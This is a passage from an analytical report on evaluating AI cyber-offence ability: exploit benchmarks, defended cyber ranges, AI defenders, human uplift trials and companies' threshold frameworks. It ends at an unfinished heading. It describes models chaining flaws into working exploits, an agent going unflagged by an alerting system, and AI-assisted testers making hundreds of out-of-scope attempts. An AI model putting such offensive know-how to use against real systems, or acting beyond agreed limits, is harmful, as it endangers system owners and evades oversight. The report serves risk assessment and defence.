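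GLM-5.3 was still clearly behind the leading models. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On another exploit benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

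The gap therefore looks much larger in scores than in months. In July, open models had built no full exploits, while a leading group had managed 20 in 41, which looked like a difference in kind. But an open model that could build complete exploits, though less often, was released only four months after Mythos Preview was announced. The lag on this ability was apparently no longer than on cyber skills in general.

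### Combining flaws in real software

Each ExploitBench task starts from one known flaw, so the benchmark tests the ability to combine flaws only indirectly. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark comes closer to what an attacker would face. It tests models against real systems, including phones, databases and online services, with their usual defences in place. Nobody plants weaknesses or tells the model where to look. Irregular sets only the starting position, the rules and the goal, such as reading a protected file, and uses a hidden piece of data to prove that the model has reached the goal.

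Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular has to estimate how difficult each challenge is. It considers factors such as the strength of the protections and how many steps an exploit would probably need, then revises the estimate after seeing what models do. It also gives credit for partial progress. In some phone challenges, for example, Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name that the model should have no legitimate way to learn. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a protection, even if it never reaches the goal.

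In one challenge, a model built a new chain of several flaws on a mobile device and gained access to private information. This is direct evidence that a model can combine flaws in a real product without a known solution to follow, but it doesn't show how often models can do this. The announcement doesn't name the model or give the number of flaws in the chain, the number of failed attempts or any model's success rate. Irregular has promised a fuller report on the challenges, scoring and results.

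Irregular also says that successive generations of models made "measurable jumps", but without the scores, readers can't tell sudden jumps from fast, steady progress. Even with the scores, models tested at different times would be difficult to compare, because a challenge can become easier or harder as software makers fix flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore compares only models that it tests at the same time.

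Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made meaningful progress on the FrontierCyber challenges but solved none of them. Like GLM-5.2 before it, the model did not turn its research into a confirmed result. It did become the first open-weight model to solve a scenario on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer operations. Irregular thinks the remaining gap to the best closed models has less to do with security knowledge than with keeping a long operation coherent and turning partial progress into results. If so, combining flaws depends partly on persisting through long tasks and is not a separate ability.

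An experiment with GLM-5.3 supports this view. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had the model attack recent versions of a widely used browser, starting from flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. In one attempt, the first flaw gave the model some control, but the browser's protections kept it from the target file. The model diagnosed its failures, dropped approaches that didn't work and added more stages until the exploit succeeded. It eventually compromised all six versions released between mid-September and late October 2026, for about $1,000 in computing costs each.

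Those six successes are not fully independent, because in the most recent versions every attack combined a publicly fixed flaw with the same additional, previously unknown flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the additional flaw to the browser's maker, who fixed it, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. An attacker can reuse one widely useful flaw in several attacks, so fixing it can break all of them at once.

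Ament and colleagues spent about as much, roughly $100,000, on similar attacks on Chrome, but those attacks failed. Whether a model can combine flaws evidently depends on the target as well as the model.

Closed frontier models have advanced further. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five multi-step exploits that an unreleased model built against widely used software, including browsers and operating systems. The exploits required little or no action from the victim. These five selected successes show that the model can build such exploits, but not how reliably it can do so.

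### Would partial credit have given warning?

The results across models fit a steep but continuous rise better than a sudden jump. The improvement extends across all the stages, GPT-5.5 falls between the other public models and Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 scores between Kimi K3 and the leaders. A jump remains possible, because the ExploitBench study mostly compares different companies' models at one point in time rather than following one series.

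On such a curve, the value of an extra point depends on the model's score. The eight points between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 brought no full exploits. Eatransform's *OpenAIのGPT-6 Astra、脆弱性の攻撃コード化ベンチマークで満点100%を記録* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own results rose from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. A perfect score means a full exploit for all 41 flaws, while the American models that averaged 76% in July managed about 20. So near the top of the scale, each extra point brought almost one more full exploit.

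Partial-credit scoring could not have provided a public warning of Mythos Preview because, according to Anthropic, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model when it came out. ExploitBench followed about a month later.

If it had existed earlier, it would have shown that several models could gain limited control but not cross the boundary. That would have been a useful sign that full exploits might be close, but it would not have reliably predicted which model would manage them first. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control on more flaws than any other public model but never crossed the boundary. GPT-5.5 gained limited control on fewer flaws and crossed the boundary twice, but it came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, too late to serve as a warning.

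The average score would have been even less informative, because it mixes easy milestones with the few that matter most to an attacker. Evaluators would learn more by counting how often each model crosses the boundary, over enough runs to catch rare successes. They could also run the test for a gate described in the theory section, by giving GPT-5.5 a working way across the boundary. If it then finished the exploit nearly as often as Mythos Preview, the case for a single decisive ability would be much stronger.

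## Tests and trials that include defenders

On an undefended network, a model can make up for poor accuracy by trying again, because a failed attempt costs only time and tokens. When defenders are watching, each attempt also gives them a chance to stop the intruder. Suppose that at every try they end the whole attack with probability *d*. If they don't, the step succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the model tries again. The chance of getting past the step is then

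(1 − d)p / (d + (1 − d)p)

and the chance of completing a 32-step attack is that number to the power of 32.

| Chance that defenders end the attack, per try | Model that succeeds on 50% of tries | Model that succeeds on 95% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 53% | 71% |
| 2% | 28% | 51% |
| 5% | 4% | 18% |

With no defenders and no limit on tokens, both models always finish. At a risk of 1% per try, the better model finishes much more often than the weaker one. But if defenders double the risk to 2%, the better model finishes 51% of the time, slightly less often than the weaker one did at 1%, so a small improvement in defence can cancel a large improvement in attack.

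Results against real organisations also vary with the defence. In August 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA described two of its simulated attacks, which ended very differently because of the security measures in place (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*). Few published tests of AI attackers include defences that respond to the attack.

### Protection software that acts on its own

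Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on each computer, raises alerts and can block what looks suspicious. For *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), Prinos and Brush installed Microsoft's EDR product on a network of eight machines. They attacked it 20 times with an automated tool from their employer, the security company Horizon3.ai. Between attacks, an AI agent chose which of the product's protection rules to switch on. Prinos and Brush drew three lessons about how such tests differ from simulations.

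The product keeps its records for security analysts, not for researchers. It reports some repeated events only once an hour, so the true number of blocks can be higher than the number recorded. The attack tool logged 15 actions that the product had stopped, but the product's records left out two of them. The records can also make a defence look more effective than it is, because one of the rules the agents chose most often reacted mainly to harmless system activity.

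The second lesson is that researchers need to check what made each block. An automatic layer of Microsoft's product, which the agents did not control, made at least 74% of the recorded blocks in seven of the eight trials. The eighth trial had only seven blocks. Across all the trials, the agents' rules accounted for less than 2% of blocks, so a test that credited every block to the AI defender would have been wrong about almost all of them.

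Third, the defence changed during the experiment. Two baseline attacks, run two days apart with the same settings, triggered 111 and 991 automatic blocking events. Alerts left over from earlier attacks may explain part of the rise. In early trials, leftover alerts had made the product so sensitive that it isolated machines and stopped several attacks in a row before they produced useful data. Prinos and Brush had to clear the alerts and release the machines between attacks.

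A real intruder cannot reset the network between attempts. The figures for 10 and 100 attempts in the theory section depend on the target staying unchanged after a failed attempt, but here failed attempts made the target harder to attack. Evaluators who reset a defended network before every run will probably overestimate how often an attacker who keeps returning to the same network would succeed.

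The experiment is less informative about how well EDR protects a company. In the combined attack and defence records, the product detected something in 86% to 100% of events but prevented no more than about 15%. Someone still has to act on the detections, and alerts from real attacks are hard to pick out. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Their own experiment covered one product, one network and one attack tool, and they leave open whether their findings apply to attackers that run on language models.

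### AI defenders on simulated networks

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had an AI agent attack the same networks with and without an AI defender.

| Network | Defender | Result without defender | Result with defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two open-source test networks, of 6 and 30 machines | Best set-up tried | All flags captured | No flags captured |
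| Military intelligence scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 machines taken over | None |
| Company scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 |
| Company scenario | alias2-mini, a smaller model | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |

In the company scenario, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it made serious mistakes in its response, including locking itself out, and saved no machines. In the military scenario it did as well as Opus 4.6, helped by protections already in place. On the open-source networks it again matched Opus 4.6 as a defender, although it had captured no flags there as an attacker, so defending a simple network apparently took less skill than attacking one.

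These conditions favored defenders. In one set-up the defender could administer every machine, and attackers on the open-source networks had only 60 minutes. The researchers measured success only by the attacker's progress, so defenders faced no penalty for shutting down a service that a real company would need. The researchers also had a commercial interest, since all of them work for the security company Alias Robotics or for the company that supplied the military and company scenarios.

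Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defended ranges to remain useful for longer than ordinary ones, because better models help both attackers and defenders. This holds only if new models improve about equally at attack and defence, but alias2-mini shows that a model can be much better at one than the other.

AISI's Zero Energy range had automatic endpoint protection but no defenders to respond to attacks, and the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and that the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The result is good evidence that automatic protection alone may not stop the strongest models. It doesn't show how these models would do against defenders who respond, and the AI defenders that succeeded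 in April faced much weaker attackers.

### Stealth and maintained access

Published tests have measured almost nothing about whether AI models can stay hidden or keep their access. To measure these abilities, evaluators would have to record how long an intruder goes unnoticed, how long defenders take to remove it, and whether it can get back in. The tests above instead count captured flags, compromised machines or blocked actions. Most of the attacks in these tests also last hours, or at most a few days, while a spy may want to stay in a network for months.

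Isolated tasks are weak evidence of whether a model can evade defenders, because a model can solve a puzzle about avoiding detection without being able to hide from people who are looking for it.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides some of the little evidence from a working system. AISI let AI agents attack a copy of its research platform, with the same monitoring as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of it. The same behaviour could therefore go unnoticed at one company and raise an alarm at another. The agent's goal was to reach data and credentials, not to stay hidden, so the exercise doesn't show how well it could have avoided detection if it had tried.

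This gap in the evidence matters more for some crimes than for others. An extortionist has to stay undetected only until the damage is done, which on Zero Energy's scale might take a day. Espionage often depends on keeping access. A model that gets better at completing attacks could therefore become useful for extortion well before it becomes useful for long-term spying, and current benchmarks would not show the difference.

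### Trials of AI as a help to defenders

Defenders have also used the models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which teams from nine British government organisations used AI to search their public code. The teams spent £13,000 on tokens and made 407 findings, at about £32 each. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Some of the weaknesses were already known and under control. The Centre doesn't report how many of the 407 were serious, or what the same teams would have found without AI, so the trial can't show how much the models added.

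The choice of model mattered less than how teams used it. With well-designed tasks, many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. Agents also produced findings much faster than people could check them, and each confirmed weakness still had to go through the usual repair process. The bottleneck argument therefore applies to defence as well as attack. If a team can check and repair ten weaknesses a week, a model that finds 200 instead of 100 does not make the team safer that week.

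AISI's two-week search of its cloud platform had a similar problem with false alarms. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took the most human time.

The other two methods were an autonomous agent and a researcher who guided a model and approved each action. Both found a weakness that let an ordinary user reach other users' data in five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI was able to fix the flaw because it looked first, but the result is also evidence of offensive skill, since an intruder with an ordinary researcher's access could have made the same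 search.

### Who gains more?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can adopt AI more freely than defenders can. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he writes that an attacker's problems are largely technical. An exploit either works or doesn't, and an automated system can learn a lot from such a clear result. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives the rest of the argument, which is that defenders often can't tell whether an action has worked. They also act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they want to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

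The tests offer some support for this. The smaller model that locked itself out would have been a liability in a real company. Prinos and Brush also note that Microsoft advises customers to spend 30 days monitoring what a new protection rule would block before enforcing it. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to get through Zero Energy.

Chismon recommends that defenders start using AI for low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat intelligence, and warns organisations not to wait for automated defence to protect them. The NCSC is planning a national system called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that the system's AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against attacks without necessarily needing human intervention.

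The argument that defenders have an advantage depends on what they can do before an attack starts. They decide how to build their networks and what to monitor, and they can close a route before any attacker finds it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists strengthening systems and detecting threats among the main uses of AI for defence. Defenders can also search their own private code, as AISI did, and companies can give them early access to new models.

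Such a head start lasts only until others catch up. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, which is roughly how long defenders may have before criminals can run something similar without safeguards. According to a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, these capabilities are likely to spread beyond one company. Patching first also has a limit, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, as in Ament and colleagues' browser experiments.

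Direct contests have not established whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI agents attacked and defended systems at the same time, with no statistically significant difference between the two sides. But such contests leave out most of what Chismon describes, since nobody loses their business when a defensive action goes wrong. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but Martin notes that attacks had not risen comparably. This is consistent with AI favoring defenders, but also with attackers being slow to adopt the new models.

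Chismon's argument is strongest for responding to an attack in progress and much weaker for finding and fixing flaws in advance, when defenders can work on a copy, test a repair and undo a mistake before it affects anyone. Well-staffed organisations can therefore probably use AI to prepare almost as freely as attackers can use it, while organisations that cannot check or install fixes get little of this benefit. A small gain in a model's skill could be enough for an attack on a small utility to succeed, even if it made no difference against a well-defended bank. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends giving municipal water systems, electric utilities and similar operators open-source tools, money and technical help.

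## Experiments with human participants

Tests of models working alone leave out the people who would use them. A criminal has to decide what to ask a model, whether to believe the answer and whether to carry on when the model gets stuck. Researchers can measure uplift more directly by giving people the same hacking tasks, allowing a random subset to use AI, and comparing the groups' success rates. AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American research institute, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026.

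### RAND's trial of chatbots

Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a whole attack. The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half the participants had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out any suggestions themselves.

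The gains mentioned earlier, 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants, were in completing the easiest chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated differences in chain completion were not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices who would otherwise have given up to finish, they probably finished slowly and made the AI group look slower than it should.

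AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Such help could lead more people to attempt an attack, but it has little effect on the number who succeed if nearly all of them fail at a later stage.

The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those, or about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards on, and a model that never refused might have helped more.

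### What a trial of this size can detect

A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of getting a significant result at the usual 5% level. The smallest gain they can detect with that reliability is roughly

smallest detectable gain ≈ 2.8 × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n]

where *p₀* is the completion rate without AI, *p₁* the rate with AI, and *n* the number of people in each group. RAND's 157 participants give about 78 per group. Results for novices or technical participants alone depend on fewer people, so the table also shows the gain that would be detectable if a subgroup made up half or a quarter of the participants.

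| Completion rate without AI | All participants (78 per group) | Half of them (39 per group) | A quarter of them (20 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 points | 22 points | 33 points |
| 20% | 20 points | 29 points | 40 points |
| 50% | 21 points | 29 points | 38 points |

The 18-point gain among novices is smaller than the detectable gain in every subgroup cell. If half the participants were novices, 8 of 39 might have finished the easiest chain without AI and 15 of 39 with it. The 95% interval for that gain would run from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 38, which is compatible both with no uplift and with AI nearly tripling the number of novices who succeed. If AI raised completion from 20% to 38%, a trial of this size would get a significant result only about 43% of the time.

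The results from the harder chains are even less informative. If none of the 78 people with AI had finished a hard chain, their true completion rate could still have been as high as 4.6%. If AI raised the rate from 0.1% to 3%, there would be thirty times as many successful attackers. But in a trial with 78 people per group, typically about two people with AI and nobody without it would finish, a difference far from statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that chatbots of 2025 did not enable most people to complete a difficult attack, but it cannot rule out a large relative increase from a very low starting point.

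Comparing the gains of novices and technical participants takes even more people, because the uncertainties in the two estimates add up. If completion rose from 20% to 38% among novices and from 50% to 55% among technical participants, a study would need about 1,650 participants to detect the 13-point difference between the gains, more than ten times as many as RAND had.

Even with more participants, a study can understate the benefit of AI if people in the control group also use it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that they may do so after hours, or come across AI through ordinary search engines. If a quarter of a control group got the full benefit of AI without the researchers knowing, a true gain of 24 points would be measured as 18. Search engines were less likely to expose people to AI in June 2023, when researchers for DFRLab's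 *Hacking with AI* (2024) had people of differing skill complete cyber war games with either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources.

Under the standard, researchers should also state what their trial had the power to detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies, which should describe how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions are useful, as RAND's finding about the first questions shows. But a government that wants to know how many more attacks to expect still needs an estimate of the size of the effect. An interval from −2 to 38 points is more informative about the trial's result than "not significant".

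### The same challenges with an agent

In April 2026, RAND tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues report that the models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process stopped responding. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had mostly failed the harder challenges after eight hours.

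At least three things had changed: the models were newer, they worked as agents, and novices no longer had to do the technical work. Because the follow-up was not a randomised trial, it cannot separate the effects of these changes. However, even without randomisation, a small number of successes is enough to show that the agents could solve the challenges.

Part of the improvement probably came from no longer relying on a person to carry out the model's suggestions. With a chatbot, the user has to understand each suggestion, follow it correctly and report what happened. Suppose a challenge takes 30 such exchanges and the user handles each one correctly 95% of the time. If no mistake can be repaired, the user completes only 21% of attempts, even if the chatbot's advice is always right. An agent avoids these mistakes because it runs the commands itself. Switching from a chatbot to an agent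 could therefore cause a large jump in completed attacks without any improvement in the model.

The usual pace of model improvement seems too slow to explain the whole change. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about six months after the newest models in the trial. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon would have grown about 2.4 times. Assuming a constant failure rate, that would raise a 5% success rate to about 29%, far short of solving every challenge. So either the 2025 models would already have done much better as agents than people did with their advice, or models improved at these challenges faster than the trend. The calculation is rough, partly because the 5% is an assumption.

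RAND could test the first possibility without any participants by running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges. To separate all the causes, it would need four groups of novices, one each for old models as chatbots, old models as agents, new models as chatbots, and new models as agents.

Researchers can also study the effect of newer models separately. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people, found that 5.2% of novices with AI completed a laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. One explanation is that laboratory work requires practical experience that no chatbot can supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found another: the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate.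 Researchers could do the same with conversations from a cyber trial and count how many of the participants' questions newer models answer correctly. This would show how much the advice had improved, though not whether novices could follow it.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out hacking tasks that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025. They think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. But researchers, not novices, ran the agent, so the experiment is better evidence that Claude Code makes the tasks possible than that anyone who can install it can do them. A novice might misread the agent's report, fail to notice that a process had stopped, or be unable to install the software, although chatbots can help with installation. The hacking puzzles were also undefended,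 so they can't establish the claim about unpatched systems.

### People and agents working together

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a later experiment with a control group, reported in *Beyond Automation*. They recruited 40 people for an eight-hour penetration test, an authorised attack meant to reveal a network's weaknesses. They paired people with similar penetration-testing experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use an AI agent. The agent was Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of one of Anthropic's. They chose this set-up partly because it seldom interrupted authorised tests with refusals.

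At first, participants could attack only the outer part of the network. Getting from there into the internal part was the hard step. Experts scored each confirmed weakness from 1 point, for harmless information, to 8 points, for complete control of a machine or its main function.

| | Without AI (20 people) | With an agent (20 people) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
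| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 | 13 | No |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI got the higher score. The difference in access to the internal network is also clear. A split of 13 to 3 would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time on Fisher's exact test, ignoring the pairing. The study had a quarter as many participants as RAND's and could reliably detect only gains of about 38 points or more from a starting rate of 15%. The observed gain was 50 points, with a 95% interval from about 24 to 76.

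The total score was a poor guide to how far an attack got. The agent working alone scored higher than the average person with AI, but it never reached the internal network. It kept working on one application in the outer network and found many weaknesses there. A benchmark that added up weaknesses would have ranked it above most attackers who got much further.

Yu and colleagues infer that people and AI together can achieve what neither could easily achieve alone. The comparison between people with and without AI supports this much better than the comparison with the agent alone, which had only one run. That run failed to get inside, but so did seven of the 20 people with AI. If the agent alone had the same 65% chance of success as they did, a single run would fail 35% of the time. Ten or twenty runs of the agent alone would have cost little and made the comparison far more informative.

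The records of what participants did are better evidence that they helped. Participants intervened 1,131 times, about 57 times each, most often to tell the agent what to do next. One agent concluded that it had exhausted every route, but it found a way into the internal network after its user asked it to look further. Another user accepted a similar conclusion and stopped. In these cases, users could help by keeping the agent going or changing its direction, which are both parts of long-horizon persistence. If newer models do this better on their own, having a person involved will be less of an advantage.

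AI also made the attackers' methods more alike. Of the 13 people with AI who got inside, 12 entered through the same application. Two of the three who succeeded without AI used a different route, which no one with AI managed to exploit. Fixing the application those 12 used might therefore have stopped many of the AI-assisted attacks, although some attackers would probably have found another way in.

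People with AI also made 505 attempts on targets outside the agreed limits, compared with 8 by people without AI. Four participants made 87% of the 505. Criminals have no such limits, but unnecessary activity could make an intruder easier to detect. The experiment doesn't show how much this would matter, because it didn't measure defenders' responses.

### Novices and trained users

RAND's trial suggests that AI helps novices more than trained people, while Yu and colleagues found a very large gain among people matched on penetration testing experience. These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. RAND tested chatbots on tasks where most people either managed the easiest chain or failed the rest. Yu and colleagues tested an agent on a network that a few people could enter without help. An expert who learns little from a chatbot may still gain a lot from an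 agent that can try ten ideas in the time a person takes to try one.

Hacking contests have many more participants but provide weaker comparisons. The training company Hack The Box ran a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges in November 2025. In it, 73.3% of teams using AI agents completed a challenge, compared with 46% of teams without AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the analysis covers 120 teams with AI and 958 without. The teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams.

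With so many teams, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to connect an agent to the contest may already have been more skilled or more committed. The advantage was smaller among the top teams, perhaps because strong hackers have less to gain from AI or because the best teams without AI were unusually good. Pogorelec (August 2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that AI-assisted teams were faster in Hack The Box's comparison, but that the top human team solved more challenges. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the highest individual score also came from someone without AI.

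The advantage from AI in the November contest was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. This should be expected even if AI multiplies a person's odds of success by the same amount on every task. Tripling the odds, for example, raises the chance of success from 1% to 3% on a very hard task, from 25% to 50% on a medium one and from 95% to 98% on an easy one. Percentage-point gains for novices and experts therefore depend heavily on which tasks the researchers choose. In a trial with only easy tasks, experts will appear to gain almost nothing. On a task that novices nearly always fail and experts sometimes complete, experts would appear to gain more than novices.

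Using AI well also takes some skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 contestants who all had an AI assistant, so it shows how people work with AI but has no control group to estimate uplift. Yu and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that security knowledge and skill in using language models both affect how well people work with them. In reverse engineering, unreliable answers can cancel out the benefit.

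AI may also affect how many novices become experts. CyLab Academy (2026), which runs hacking contests for students, compared its results from 2021 to 2026. New contestants arrived better prepared than in any earlier year, but since AI tools spread, returning students have improved only about half as fast as before. This difference remained after adjusting for how long students had used the platform. The data are observational, and the students who return may have changed for other reasons. If AI is the cause, it gives beginners an immediate advantage but slows their development of the skills that still distinguished the best human teams in 2026.

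### Measuring the bottleneck

After their trial, Aguirre and colleagues advised evaluators to focus on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 novices attempt an attack. 60% get through the early stages, 2% of those pass the bottleneck, and half of those who pass it finish, which gives six successful attacks. Raising the bottleneck pass rate from 2% to 4% would double that number, while raising the early-stage rate from 60% to 62% would hardly change it.

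Trials would also be more informative if participants started at the bottleneck. In a trial of RAND's size, with 78 people per group, only about 16 per group would attempt the bottleneck if everyone started at the beginning and a fifth got that far. With a baseline success rate of 20%, the trial could then reliably detect only a gain of 44 percentage points or more. If all 78 started at the bottleneck, it could detect a gain of 20 points. The comparison would also be fairer, because when AI helps people through the early stages, weaker participants who would otherwise have dropped out reach the bottleneck, and the AI group's success rate there may look worse than it should.

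But researchers first have to know where the bottleneck is, and it differs between attackers. A beginner may get stuck at the first command, while the participants in the experiment by Yu and colleagues all gained a foothold in the outer network and mostly got stuck on the way further in. Once AI helps attackers past one bottleneck, another stage can become the main limit. In the invented example, raising the success rate at the bottleneck from 2% to 60% produces 180 successful attacks, and the final stage then limits the total more. Researchers who kept measuring the old bottleneck would find large gains that no longer mattered much.

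The most important limits on agents may lie outside the tasks in these experiments. In RAND's follow-up, the agent could complete every technical step in the challenges, so testing people on the step where they got stuck in 2025 would now reveal little. It would be more useful to give novices an agent and record where they need help. They might fail to install it, misunderstand its reports, accept too early that an attack is impossible, or be unable to use the access they gain. Trials that count such failures could detect when a small improvement in an agent makes a person's help unnecessary.

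Researchers should also measure completed attacks. A person who starts halfway through a chain has not learned the network by working through the earlier steps, and success on one step does not guarantee success on the whole chain. Measuring both single steps and completed attacks would test the assumption behind RAND's advice that gains at the supposed bottleneck lead to more completed attacks.

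If the tasks stayed fixed, researchers could repeat the measurement with each new generation of models. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who work on uplift studies, lists standard task libraries and versioned test systems among the emerging solutions. When RAND published its trial in May 2026, the newest models in it were about nine months old, but by reusing its challenges RAND was able to publish results for newer models only a month later. A fixed set of tasks can become too easy, however, and agents already solve all of RAND's challenges. New tasks would need to be hard enough that people with current agents sometimes fail, and Sperisen and colleagues think the tasks should probably include active defenders.

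## How AI companies decide that a threshold has been crossed

An AI company has to decide whether to release a model without waiting for better trials. In documents called frontier safety frameworks, companies promise stronger safeguards for models that reach a given level of ability. Benchmark scores, progress through simulated networks and experts' reports all come in degrees, but the company must give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model has reached that level. The clearest public example comes from OpenAI, which rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber ability and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical", and published results for both models on many of the same tests.

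### What counts as crossing

A company could define its threshold by the computing power used to train a model, the risk the model creates, a harmful outcome it makes possible, or what it can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies chose thresholds based on what a model can do, called capability thresholds. Risk is what matters, but it is very hard to estimate, and computing power is a poor guide to danger even though it is easy to measure. The table paraphrases the main cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026.

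| Company | Threshold | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Single level | Gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Single level | Greatly improves or automates sophisticated destructive attacks, for instance by finding new zero-day exploit chains |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
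| Meta | Three separate outcomes | Breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish; reliably exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; or causes widespread economic damage through scams |
| Microsoft | High | Gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Microsoft | Critical | Helps a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or helps experts develop new strategies against hardened targets |
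| OpenAI | High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI | Critical | Builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems with no human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |

Amazon's and Microsoft's definitions depend on how much the model helps a person with a given level of skill, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do by itself. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold without crossing another's. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found high-impact zero-days in widely used systems during outside testing. That seems close to Amazon's definition, but OpenAI placed the model below its own top level.

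Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major sign that a threshold has been crossed, and several also refer to well-protected targets. By defining thresholds this way, the companies assume that some abilities matter much more than others, which is close to assuming that attacks have gates. But they haven't agreed on what "significant" help means or what counts as state-of-the-art security. The Forum also notes that the frameworks barely cover highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these could do the most harm.

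### From scores to a verdict

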